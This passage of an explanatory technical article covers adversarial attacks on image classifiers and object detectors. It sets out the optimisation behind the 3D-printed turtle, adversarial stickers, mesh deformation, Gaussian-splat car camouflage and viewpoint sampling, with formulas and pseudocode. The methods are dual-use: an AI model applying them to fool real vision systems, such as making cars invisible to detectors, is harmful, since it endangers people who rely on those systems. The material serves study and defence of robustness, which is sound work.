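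The average log-probability also sets a floor under the targeted success rate. Let $L$ be the average of $-\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid t(x'))$ over the range of views. Any view in which the target has less than half of the probability contributes more than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, before averaging. The share of such views therefore can't exceed $L/\ln 2$. In every other view the target has at least half of the probability, so (exact ties aside) it is the top label:

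$$A \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Here $A$ is again the targeted success rate. An average loss of 0.069 guarantees a rate of at least 90%. The rate may be higher, because the target can be the most probable label with less than half of the probability when the rest is spread over a thousand labels.

### Measuring the change in the picture

People see the object rather than its flat texture, so Athalye and colleagues measured the size of the change in the rendered pictures. For each random view, the program draws the object twice, once with the original texture and once with the altered one, and measures the difference between the two pictures, $d(t(x'), t(x))$. The average of these differences over views is the perceived distance.

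This makes the same change count more in some parts of the texture than in others. In the three-cell example, changing cell 2 by 0.2 shows up in both views and adds 0.2 to the average change. The same change to cell 1 shows up only in A and adds 0.1. Recolouring a fourth cell that neither view showed would add nothing, but it wouldn't help the attack either. On a real object, changing a patch that looks large from many sides adds more than changing one tucked into a fold. Because the limit applies only to the average, one view may look much more altered than the others.

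There is also a practical difficulty. When the limit applies to each value of a flat picture separately, the program can enforce it by clipping. No such simple rule tells it how to bring a texture back within a limit on average perceived distance, because every cell affects many views at once. Athalye and colleagues instead subtracted the distance from the score, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

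$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between success and visibility. Raising the target's probability from 50% to 99% in every view adds about 0.68 to the first term. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a texture change that achieves this improves the objective only if it adds less than 6.8 units of distance. A larger $\lambda$ penalises colour changes more and keeps the object closer to its original look, while $\lambda = 0$ removes the penalty.

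LAB, standardised in 1976, describes a colour with one number for lightness and two for hue and strength of colour. Ordinary image files store amounts of red, green and blue, and equal steps in those amounts can look very unequal to a person. LAB spaces colours so that the straight-line distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look. The formula converts both pictures to LAB, subtracts one from the other and takes the Euclidean length of the result.

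In the October 2017 version of the paper, Athalye and colleagues squared the distance used as the penalty, so doubling a colour change quadrupled the penalty. In the 2018 version, doubling the change only doubles it. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which version a given $\lambda$ comes from, because the same value constrains the search differently in each.

### Why a few random views per step are enough

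No program can compute the average over every possible view, since there are infinitely many. It can estimate the gradient of that average cheaply, though, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Let $\ell(x', t)$ stand for everything inside the square brackets of the last formula. As long as the rule for drawing views doesn't depend on the texture,

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\ell(x', t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(x', t)\big]$$

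So the program draws $n$ views independently and averages their gradients:

$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'}\, \ell(x', t_i)$$

Each term in the sum has the true gradient as its expected value, and therefore so does $g$. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. A particular draw may miss, but the misses don't lean in any direction. This is true even with one view per step. Drawing more views only reduces the scatter, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the same identity to attack classifiers that randomly transform their own input.)

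In the three-cell example, using the raw margins for simplicity, a program that draws one view per step gets a push of (4, −4, 0) from A or (0, 4, −4) from B, with equal chances. The average of the two is (2, 0, −2), which is the gradient of the averaged margin, though neither push alone points in that direction. Cell 2 moves down for A and up for B, and over many small steps these movements largely cancel. The push on cell 2 has a standard deviation of 4 with one view per step and about 0.6 with 40 views.

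How much does the remaining noise matter? Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems, in which any downhill path leads to the best answer. After $N$ steps, the error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the scatter of the gradient estimates. Averaging $n$ views divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so the second term depends on $nN$, the total number of views drawn. By that term alone, 40 views a step for 100 steps are as good as 10 views a step for 400. The first term favours more steps. A neural network's scores are not convex, so the result is a guide and not a guarantee.

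Sitawarin and colleagues also found that the averaging method affects how noisy the gradients are. Among the losses they compared, EOT's average of log losses gave the most scattered gradients and the weakest attack. Averaging the raw scores over views first, then computing a margin from the result, worked better. But their classifier made its decision by averaging its predictions over many transformed copies of a picture, so a strong success on one copy could partly make up for a failure on another. Each photograph of the turtle gets its own label, so the trade in the last row of the three-cell table would be a failure there. Their finding may therefore not carry over to solid objects.

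### The loop

The procedure for a solid object fits in a few lines. The batch of 40 views comes from Athalye and colleagues' simulations.

```
given:  original texture x, target label y_adv,
        penalty weight lambda, step size a

x'    = x
batch = 40 random views

repeat until the score stops improving:
    replace at least 8 views in the batch with new random ones
    total = 0
    for each view t in the batch:
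        altered  = picture of the object with texture x', seen in view t
        original = picture of the object with texture x,  seen in view t
        gain  = log of the classifier's probability for y_adv on "altered"
        cost  = LAB distance between "altered" and "original"
        total = total + gain - lambda * cost
    score = total / 40
    g  = gradient of score with respect to x'
    x' = x' + a * g
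    clip every value of x' to the range 0 to 1

draw new random views and count how many receive y_adv
```

In each pass through the inner loop, both pictures must use the same draw of $t$, including the same random noise. Otherwise the distance would partly measure the difference between two camera positions. At the very start the two pictures are identical, so the distance is zero, and the gradient of an unsquared distance is undefined there. A working program has to avoid this, for instance by adding a little random noise to the starting texture.

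Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next because rendering each new pose takes time. If the program replaces eight of the 40 views at every step, a view stays in the batch for five steps on average. This weakens the argument about bias a little, because the program has already adjusted the texture to suit the reused views. Only the new views give a strictly unbiased estimate of how the current texture performs. However, the final count uses newly drawn views, so a texture that worked only on the views in its batch would score badly.

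The same averaging is still in use. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) varies the viewpoint and the object's pose and distance during rendering, then applies random changes such as blur and contrast to the rendered image. *Tex3D* also uses EOT to prepare its textures for physical objects.

### What the simulations found

The average success rates in the previous section, 96.4% for flat pictures and 83.4% for solid objects, come from EOT. For the flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, gave each a random target label, and used a fixed $\lambda$.

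The ten solid models were a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. For each of the 200 pairs of model and target, Athalye and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ fixed in advance.

| | Flat pictures | Solid objects |
|---|---|---|
| Altered examples | 1,000 | 200 |
| Random views tested per example | 1,000 | 100 |
| Target label, mean share of views | 96.4% | 83.4% |
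| Standard deviation across examples | 4.4 points | 21.7 points |
| Correct label after alteration | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Correct label before alteration | 70.0% | 68.8% |

The two standard deviations differ more than the means do. In the October version of the paper, the worst of the 1,000 flat pictures received its target label in 80.1% of views. That version tested only five solid models, with 100 textures in all. These textures received their target labels in 84.0% of views on average, but the worst did so in none of its 100 views and the best in all of them. Athalye and colleagues note that the results for solid objects have a long tail of low scores. Most of the objects therefore probably did better than the mean.

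Two published illustrations suggest that the attack may be weakest in views where the unaltered object is also hard to classify. In one, the altered turtle has the target "jigsaw puzzle", and the target's probability is 100%, 99%, 99% and 83% in four random poses. In the pose with 83%, the classifier gave the unaltered turtle only a 20% chance of being a turtle. Similarly, a Persian cat with the target "jacamar", a bird, has its lowest target probability in the view where the unaltered cat did worst. Two pictures are weak evidence, but a view that shows too little of the turtle to identify it could plausibly also show too little of the adversarial pattern.

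Athalye and colleagues report that solid objects generally need a larger change than flat pictures, but their published figures can't show how much larger. The 2018 paper gives an average distance per pixel of $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for flat pictures and $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for solid objects, and labels both as LAB distances. This is the source of the hundredfold difference mentioned in the previous section. The earlier October version gives $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and labels both as distances in red, green and blue (RGB). The figure for flat pictures stayed the same while its label changed, so it is probably still in RGB. Lightness in LAB runs from 0 to 100, whereas the colour values in the experiments run from 0 to 1, so the change of unit alone could produce a factor of about a hundred.

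### The puzzle of the smallest λ

According to the 2018 paper, its authors tried the four weights and kept the texture made with "the smallest λ that still maintained" a targeted success rate of 90% on 100 held-out random views. (The paper prints an upside-down question mark before "90%", presumably a typesetting error for "more than".) Taken literally, this rule is odd, because $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty for visible change, so the smallest value allows the largest change. Keeping the largest $\lambda$ that reaches 90% would give the least visible texture that still works.

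The likeliest explanation is a slip carried over from related work. Carlini and Wagner put their constant $c$ on the other term and minimised

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $f$ is the attack's loss. There, a small $c$ does favour a small change, so it makes sense to choose the smallest $c$ that succeeds. When they checked this rule, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could find 70% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues have the same mismatch as the turtle paper: their constant multiplies the size of the change, but they describe a search for its minimum.

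If Athalye and colleagues really kept the smallest $\lambda$, fainter textures would have passed the same test. If they meant the largest, their textures are about as faint as four values of $\lambda$ allowed. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and the October version doesn't contain the sentence.

Whichever rule they used, at least 15 of the 200 textures must have scored below 90% in the final test. If more than 185 had scored at least 90%, the mean would have been above 83.4% even if all the others had scored zero.

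### When no texture works

Athalye and colleagues describe two ways EOT can fail. First, the limit on visible change may be too tight for any attack to succeed. With changes of at most 0.2 to the three-cell texture, the two margins sum to at most −0.4, so the attack must fail from at least one view.

The second is that the range of transformations is too wide. For example, if a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, the classifier sees pure noise whatever the texture was, so the texture has no effect on the label.

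A range can be too wide without destroying the picture. Add a third view to the example, showing cells 3 and 1, with the margin

$$m_C = 4x_3 - 4x_1 - 1$$

The three margins now add up to −3 for every possible texture, so at least one view always fails. The other two can still succeed. The texture (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) keeps its margin of 0.2 in A and B but fails in C, where its margin is −3.4.

But the average log-probability is highest for a different texture. In the version with only two labels, this is the original texture, for which all three margins equal −1. The target has a probability of 27% in every view and wins in none of them. Fooling A and B would reduce the target's probability in C to 3%, which would lower the average more than the gains in A and B would raise it. The property that keeps EOT from sacrificing a difficult view can thus lead to a texture that fails in views where it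 could have won. A real network has far more cells and far less regular scores, so such an exact conflict between views is unlikely. Still, a few nearly impossible views within the range could make the texture less effective in the others.

When the attack still succeeds, a wider range of views generally requires a larger change. Athalye and colleagues report that a picture needs less alteration to stay adversarial under rotations of up to 30 degrees than under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. The objective contains only the views in $\mathcal{T}$, so EOT does not guarantee that the attack works from any other view.

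### One object from many views, or one pattern on many pictures

EOT is easy to confuse with an earlier idea. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint pattern, added to almost any natural photograph, makes a classifier mislabel it. Such a universal perturbation also has to work in many cases at once, and its targeted version looks much like EOT on paper:

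$$\max_{\delta} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid x + \delta)\big]$$

A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ computed by averaging over $\mathcal{X}$, a collection of photographs of different things, and it always covers the same pixels. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes this use of one pattern for all inputs as the only technical difference from a standard attack. EOT instead averages over views of one object, so the pattern moves, shrinks and partly disappears as the object turns.

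In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, which are designed to work across many images, are no more resistant to transformations than ordinary ones. EOT's objective also does nothing to make the turtle's texture work on another object, such as a teddy bear.

An attacker can also average over both scenes and views. Athalye and colleagues note that the makers of the adversarial patch, a small picture that causes a chosen label when placed in a scene, used EOT to compute it. The patch has to work at different sizes and angles in scenes its makers have never seen. The turtle's texture only has to work on the turtle, but because the turtle is three-dimensional, its maker needs a renderer that can trace every pixel back to the texture.

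## Deciding what to alter and how to render it

EOT works only if software can compute how the target label's score changes with each spot of the texture. The classifier's gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the score, and the renderer, the software that draws the object, has to supply the effect of each spot of the texture on each pixel. How hard this second effect is to compute depends on what the attacker alters, and colour is the easiest choice.

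### From texture to picture

To draw a mesh, a renderer follows a line from the camera through each pixel and finds the first triangle the line hits. It uses the positions of that triangle's corners on the texture to work out where on the texture the line lands. It then blends the texture cells nearest that point, giving closer cells more weight, and adjusts the result for the light. A pixel whose line misses the object shows the background.

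Where a line lands depends on the shape and the pose, but not on the colours. For a fixed pose, each pixel is therefore a weighted sum of a few texture cells plus a constant, and Athalye and colleagues write the whole picture as

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Here $x$ lists the texture's values, each row of $M$ holds the weights for one pixel, and $b$ is the background.

A small example has a texture with three cells and a picture with two pixels. Pixel 1 lands between cells 1 and 2, closer to cell 1. Pixel 2 lies on the object's outline, so cell 2 fills half of it and a white background with brightness 1 fills the other half. Cell 3 is on the far side of the object.

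$$\begin{pmatrix} p_1 \\ p_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The texture (0.4, 0.8, 0.6) gives pixels of 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose that the target's log-probability rises at a rate of 2 as pixel 1 gets brighter and falls at a rate of 3 as pixel 2 does. Multiplying these rates by the transpose of $M$ gives the gradient for the texture:

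$$M^\top \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

So the attacker should brighten cell 1 and darken cell 2, although darkening cell 2 also makes pixel 1 slightly darker, which works against the attack. Cell 3 has a gradient of zero because the camera can't see it. The formula also limits which pictures are possible. No texture can bring pixel 2 below 0.5, whereas someone editing the image file could set it to 0.

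Athalye and colleagues changed an existing renderer so that it returned the texture position behind each pixel. Their program used these positions to build $M$ and $b$ and then differentiated the formula, so the renderer itself didn't have to be differentiable. However, the program must compute a new $M$ and $b$ for every pose. They simulated lighting changes by multiplying the colours by random factors and adding random amounts, which keeps the formula linear.

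### Shadows, gloss and moving edges

The renderer that Xiao and colleagues used for *MeshAdv* also works out how much light falls on each triangle. It gives triangle $i$ the colour

$$c_i = t_i \circ \Big(a + \sum_j l_j \max(d_j \cdot n_i,\ 0)\Big)$$

where $t_i$ is the triangle's own colour, $a$ is light that comes equally from everywhere, $l_j$ and $d_j$ are the colour and direction of lamp $j$, and $n_i$ is the direction the triangle faces. The symbol $\circ$ means that red, green and blue are multiplied separately. With $a = 0.3$ and one lamp of strength 0.7, a triangle facing the lamp receives a brightness of 1, one turned 60 degrees away receives 0.65, and one facing backwards receives 0.3.

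This formula treats every surface as matt. It also leaves out shadows, so a turtle's flipper stays bright under the shell, and it ignores light that bounces from one surface to another. For a fixed pose and fixed lamps, a better renderer could add shadows and most highlights and still use $Mx + b$, because a shadow only shrinks some of the weights in $M$, and a white highlight that doesn't depend on the paint only adds to $b$. Bounced light doesn't fit the formula, because the light that reaches the camera from cell 2 after bouncing off cell 1 is proportional to $x_1 x_2$, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

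Shape is harder still. Moving a corner of the mesh tilts the neighbouring triangles, which changes their shading smoothly, but it can also slide an edge across a pixel, which makes the pixel jump from one colour to another. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect the nearby edge.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, ignored the jumps, reasoning that a tiny enough movement doesn't change which triangle a pixel shows. Their renderer is fast because it computes only the change in shading. It handled more than 100,000 adjustable numbers, while an earlier differentiable renderer, OpenDR, ran out of memory above 3,500. The renderer in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* instead blurs the edges of each triangle and makes surfaces in front slightly transparent, so a small movement always changes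 the picture a little.

### Texture maps, coloured triangles and stickers

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works related to attacks with differentiable renderers. Fifteen altered texture, seven shape, five the position or pose of objects, two lighting, and one the camera.

An attacker who alters colours still has to decide where to store them. A texture map can hold fine detail even on a large flat triangle, but making the map requires flattening the surface, and a poor flattening stretches the pattern. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) limited this stretching in patterns for cars by adjusting the map in modelling software before the attack, working outwards from the middle of each surface. Some distortion always remains, because a curved surface can't lie completely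 flat.

Giving each triangle a single colour avoids the map. Xiao and colleagues did this, but the triangles then set the finest possible detail, so they first divided their meshes into more of them. Other attacks optimise a colour at each corner of the mesh. (The attack in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* has a neural network produce the colours.)

A flat sticker, such as the adversarial patch mentioned earlier, needs no 3D model at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a round patch that makes classifiers answer "toaster". Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be photograph $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a rotation and resizing $t$. The patch is the solution of

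$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\text{toaster} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of their computed patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches of several sizes at random places in test pictures, using 400 pictures for each size. The computed patch worked much better than a photograph of a real toaster, so the classifier was responding to more than the presence of a toaster.

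Brown and colleagues suggest that the sticker works partly because of how classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier learns to name whatever stands out most. The sticker is therefore a different kind of result from the turtle, because people can see that something odd is on the table and the right label is less clear. Brown and colleagues did, however, disguise a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. A flat sticker also can't be seen from behind, and they advised keeping theirs within 20 degrees of upright.

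### Bending the shape instead

Could an attacker leave the colours alone and change only the shape? Xiao and colleagues tried this with the plain-coloured models from their recolouring test, which show things that people recognise by their form. Their program moved the corners of the mesh to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2$$

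The first term falls as the target label becomes more likely. In the second, $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of corner $i$, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. This term penalises differences in how neighbouring corners move, so the surface bends smoothly instead of forming spikes, but it doesn't limit how far a corner moves.

For each class they drew 72 combinations of camera and lighting, keeping only those in which both DenseNet and Inception-v3 classified the original correctly. The targets were the same as in the recolouring test, and the camera and light again stayed fixed during each attack.

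| What changed | Classifier | Success, average target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | DenseNet | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | Inception-v3 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Colour | DenseNet | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Colour | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% |

The surface moved most in sharply curved places near the camera, such as edges, where a small shift tilts the surface a lot and so changes its shading. Xiao and colleagues also used bent shapes to make a detector miss a table or a chair.

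Forty-nine people viewed the altered pictures for two seconds each and chose between the true class and the target. They chose the true class in 99.29% of trials, which is good evidence that the aeroplanes still looked like aeroplanes and not like bicycles. The test didn't measure whether people noticed the bending, because they only had to choose between two classes.

The near-perfect success rates apply to views that the program had optimised for. To see what happens elsewhere, Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape for 5, 10 or 15 horizontal camera angles and tested it from 20 new angles in the same range. These are the targeted success rates:

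| Views used in the attack | 45–60° | 35–70° | 15–75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Dividing the width of each range by the number of views gives the average gap between views, and this gap predicts the results well. Success falls almost steadily from 79% with a gap of one degree to 28% with a gap of twelve. Unlike EOT, the attack used the same views at every step, so some of the drop is probably due to the overfitting to fixed views described earlier. The table doesn't show how much fresh random views would have helped.

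Liu, Tao and colleagues had much less success over a wider range of views. For a single view, their program could deform a correctly classified turtle until the classifier labelled it "assault rifle" with 87% confidence. But shapes optimised for five views fooled the classifier in only 3.6% of other views, compared with 64.2% when they changed the lighting instead. Lighting changes may carry over better because they affect the whole object at once, but an attacker has little control over sunlight outdoors.

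Changing the renderer also weakened the reshaped objects. The second renderer in Xiao and colleagues' transfer test, where about 60% of the objects still caused an error but few got the intended label, was Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic program. The camera and lamps stayed the same. For Inception-v3, the error rate ranged from 32% for objects meant to look like chairs to 83% for those meant to look like bicycles. (Xiao and colleagues had chosen the views for accuracy under the simple renderer, so the switch to Mitsuba may have caused some of these errors by itself.)

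They used another method to get a chosen label in Mitsuba. Given a finished Mitsuba picture, their program estimated the camera position from the object's outline and approximated the lighting with five lamps and a uniform ambient light. It used those estimates to deform an airliner, adding small random changes to the camera and lamps at each step, as EOT does. When Mitsuba rendered the deformed airliner in the original scene, the classifier labeled it "hammerhead", the target. This single example doesn't establish a success rate, but it suggests that part of the problem was fitting the shape too closely to one renderer's camera and lighting.

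### Why colour is the easiest thing to change

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, compared attacks on pixels with attacks on the physical properties of a scene. They attacked 233 rendered pictures that two classifiers labelled correctly, aiming for any wrong label. The table gives the change as the typical difference per pixel in the final picture, in thousandths of the brightness range.

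| What changed | AlexNet, success | AlexNet, change | ResNet-34, success | ResNet-34, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Direction the surface faces | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

Physical changes succeeded less often and altered the picture more. Zeng and colleagues explain that one physical setting usually changes many pixels at once. Brightening a lamp, for example, lightens a whole side of the object, including pixels the attacker would rather darken. Of these changes, altering the direction of the surface worked best because the program could set it separately at each point of the picture. Xiao and colleagues object that directions chosen this way may not fit together into any real shape.

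In a second test, Zeng and colleagues let the attack change even fewer settings: 14 numbers describing the light and the object's rotation, position and overall colour. They drew the objects in Blender, a realistic renderer that supplies no gradients, so the attack estimated each gradient by nudging a number up and down and comparing the scores. The attack succeeded on 14 of 102 pictures against AlexNet and 6 of 102 against ResNet-34. Pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102 pictures, respectively.

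They also searched for lighting, materials and surface directions that would reproduce a successful pixel attack on AlexNet. The resulting pictures kept the wrong label in only 8 cases. But an attacker can physically reproduce a change to one pixel by changing the surface's own colour at that spot. From a single viewpoint, recolouring the texture therefore gives an attacker nearly the same freedom as editing pixels, which largely explains why texture attacks are the most common. The attacker loses much of that freedom when the same texture has to work from many sides.

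### Combining realism with gradients

Renderers that supply gradients have tended to draw less realistic pictures than simulators that don't. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) report in *UNDREAM* that attacks often fail when researchers optimise a pattern outside the simulator and paste it in afterwards, because the simulator's light and materials change how the pattern looks. Three recent tools each combine two renderers to avoid this problem.

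Liu, Yan and colleagues split the picture. A realistic renderer draws the surroundings and the unpainted parts of a car, such as its windows, while a differentiable one draws the painted panels. A mask $P$, equal to 1 on the panels and 0 elsewhere, joins the two pictures:

$$I = I_{\text{diff}} \cdot P + I_{\text{real}} \cdot (1 - P)$$

The gradient reaches the paint through the first term, but the detector receives the pattern only as the simpler renderer draws it. *Tex3D* splits rendering in a similar way for robots. At each step, the simulator MuJoCo passes the object's pose, the camera and the lighting to Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer from NVIDIA. Nvdiffrast draws the object, the program places it in the MuJoCo scene, and the updated texture goes back to MuJoCo for the next step.

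UNDREAM uses Unreal Engine 5 to give the attacked model realistically lit images of the pattern in a full scene. It computes how each pixel affects the model's output, then uses a matching scene in Mitsuba to convert those pixel gradients into changes to the texture. (Xiao and colleagues used Mitsuba as their realistic renderer before it could supply gradients.) The resulting gradient is approximate wherever Unreal and Mitsuba would draw the object differently.

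In UNDREAM's example scenes, one such attack cut a model's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%, with no limit on how visible the change could be. Phute and colleagues also show a sphere whose texture changed noticeably only on the side facing the camera. This is the zero gradient of cell 3 on a larger scale, so the attack leaves the far side of such an object practically untouched.

### Objects made of coloured splats

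3D Gaussian splatting, a newer way to store a scene, uses a large set of soft, coloured blobs called splats instead of triangles. It builds the scene from ordinary photographs and gives each splat a position, size, rotation and opacity. The renderer draws a picture by projecting the splats onto the image and blending them. This process is fast, realistic and differentiable, which makes it attractive for attacks.

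Each splat can also change colour with the viewing direction. As Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, explain, a splat typically stores nine coefficients for each of red, green and blue, 27 in all. Its colour from direction $d$ is

$$c(d) = \sum_{j=1}^{9} k_j Y_j(d)$$

where the $k_j$ are the stored coefficients and the $Y_j$ are spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns on a sphere. The purpose is to reproduce reflections, but an attacker can use the same numbers to show different things from different sides.

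In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with a digital car in an attack called CLOAK. They trained the splats on 110 ordinary views, 80 overhead views in which the car had the texture of a road, and 20 rear views that showed a stop sign. The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 ordinary views but missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead ones. It might have missed some of those anyway, since detectors often struggle with cars seen from above. *ComplicitSplat* reduces this problem by counting only views in which a detector had found the unaltered car. By that measure, a road texture succeeded in 51% of views and a grass texture in 65% across six detectors. A car that looks like grass from above is closer to ordinary camouflage than to the turtle, because people might miss it too.

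Their other attack, DAGGER, uses the detector's gradients to target a chosen label. With full access to the detector Faster R-CNN, it took 11 steps of changing the colour coefficients of a car's splats before the detector reported a person with more than 70% confidence.

None of this gives an attacker a texture to print. A splat can be dark from the left and bright from the right, but ordinary ink puts one colour at each point, and on a matt surface that colour looks much the same from every side. The three-cell texture from the previous section shows how much view-dependent colour helps the attack. Cell 2 had to be dark in view A and bright in view B, so a single texture had to change its cells by more than 0.25 to succeed in both. If cell 2 could have a different colour in each view, any change above 0.125 would be enough, and changes of 0.2 would give a margin of 0.6 in both views. But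 printing the average of cell 2's two colours gives the texture (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), which fails in both views with a margin of −0.2.

A high success rate on splats is therefore weak evidence about physical objects unless each splat keeps the same colour from all directions. *ComplicitSplat* does not cover printed objects, but it includes a test with one fixed colour per splat. In that test, the attack on overhead views remained about as strong for most detectors, so the changing colours mainly hide the disguise from other angles.

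Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *R-PGA* while designing camouflage for real cars. Their program produced a different pattern for each viewpoint instead of one that a person could apply to a car. They replaced each splat's direction-dependent colour with a fixed surface colour and physical properties such as roughness, and computed the effect of light separately. They could then change the paint without changing the reflections, and test one pattern under many kinds of light. Compared with the best rival method, the attack lowered detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, by a further 6.56% in simulation and 6.12% in physical tests. It is designed to hide the car, not to force a chosen label.

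## Choosing which viewpoints to cover

No test can include every possible view of an object, so a claim that an object keeps its label "from any viewpoint" refers to a distribution, which is a range of views and a rule for sampling from it. The attacker picks the distribution before computing the texture, and readers need to know it to interpret the success rate.

### The turtle's range

For their simulated objects, Athalye and colleagues drew each of these conditions independently and uniformly:

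| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | Any |
| Distance from the camera | 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 units |
| Background | One flat colour, with red, green and blue each between 0.1 and 1.0 |

(The paper also mentions lighting changes in simulation, but its tables give ranges for them only for the printed objects.)

The simulated viewpoints cover every rotation but only a narrow range of everything else. Apparent width is roughly proportional to one over the distance, so a turtle at 3.0 units looks only about 17% narrower than one at 2.5. At 10 units it would cover about a sixteenth as many pixels as at 2.5, but the simulations include no views from anywhere near that distance. They also contain no tables, lawns or hands. The flat pictures were rotated by at most 22.5 degrees either way, but their size varied by a factor of 1.56,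 compared with 1.2 for the solid objects.

The average targeted success rate of 83.4% in simulation applies to this distribution. Athalye and colleagues state no distribution for the photographed views that gave the printed turtle's 82% rate, so they avoid calling those views random.

### Drawing directions evenly

"Any rotation" still needs a rule for drawing rotations. The obvious one is to pick the camera's longitude and latitude uniformly, but MathWorld's *Sphere Point Picking* explains that this bunches the points near the poles. Circles of latitude shrink towards a pole, so a one-degree band there has much less area than a one-degree band at the equator, yet it receives just as many points. If $\theta$ is the longitude and $\varphi$ the angle from the top pole, a small patch of a sphere of radius 1 has the area

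$$d\Omega = \sin\varphi \, d\theta \, d\varphi$$

Drawing both angles uniformly gives a density of viewpoints $2/(\pi \sin\varphi)$ times that of an even spread over the sphere, where $\varphi$ is the angle from straight up. This ratio is 0.64 at the equator and 3.7 at ten degrees from a pole. Directions within 30 degrees of straight up or down make up 13% of the sphere but get a third of the draws.

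The correction takes two numbers $u$ and $v$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets

$$\theta = 2\pi u, \qquad \varphi = \cos^{-1}(2v-1)$$

$\cos\varphi$ is the height of a point on the sphere, from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so the second formula draws the height uniformly. This spreads the points evenly over the sphere because slices of equal thickness have equal surface area.

These two angles set the camera's position. A third angle, drawn uniformly from the full circle, sets its roll about the line of sight. Turning the object by three uniform random angles, one about each axis, would instead crowd the viewpoints around the equator, as Bourke (2020) points out in *Uniform vector on sphere given rotation angles*.

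Drawing latitude uniformly samples views near the poles too often, which can change a published result. Suppose a texture gets its target label in every view within 30 degrees of either pole and in 70% of the rest. Its true success rate over all directions is 74%, but a test that draws latitude uniformly would measure 80%. The same mistake during optimisation gives the top and bottom of the object too much influence over the colours. Athalye and colleagues list rotation only as "any", with uniform sampling, which could mean uniform angles or evenly spread directions.

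An even spread of viewpoints suits a toy that people can pick up and turn over, but not a parked car, which nobody sees from below. For the car, a tester may reasonably give more weight to the directions where cameras are. Readers need to know the weights to interpret the result.

### The average view and the worst one

Even with well-chosen views, an average can hide a side that fails. EOT maximises the average log-probability of the target label. An attacker could instead maximise the lowest one, over a set of views $S$:

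$$\max_{x'} \ \min_{t \in S} \ \log P(y_{\text{adv}} \mid t(x'))$$

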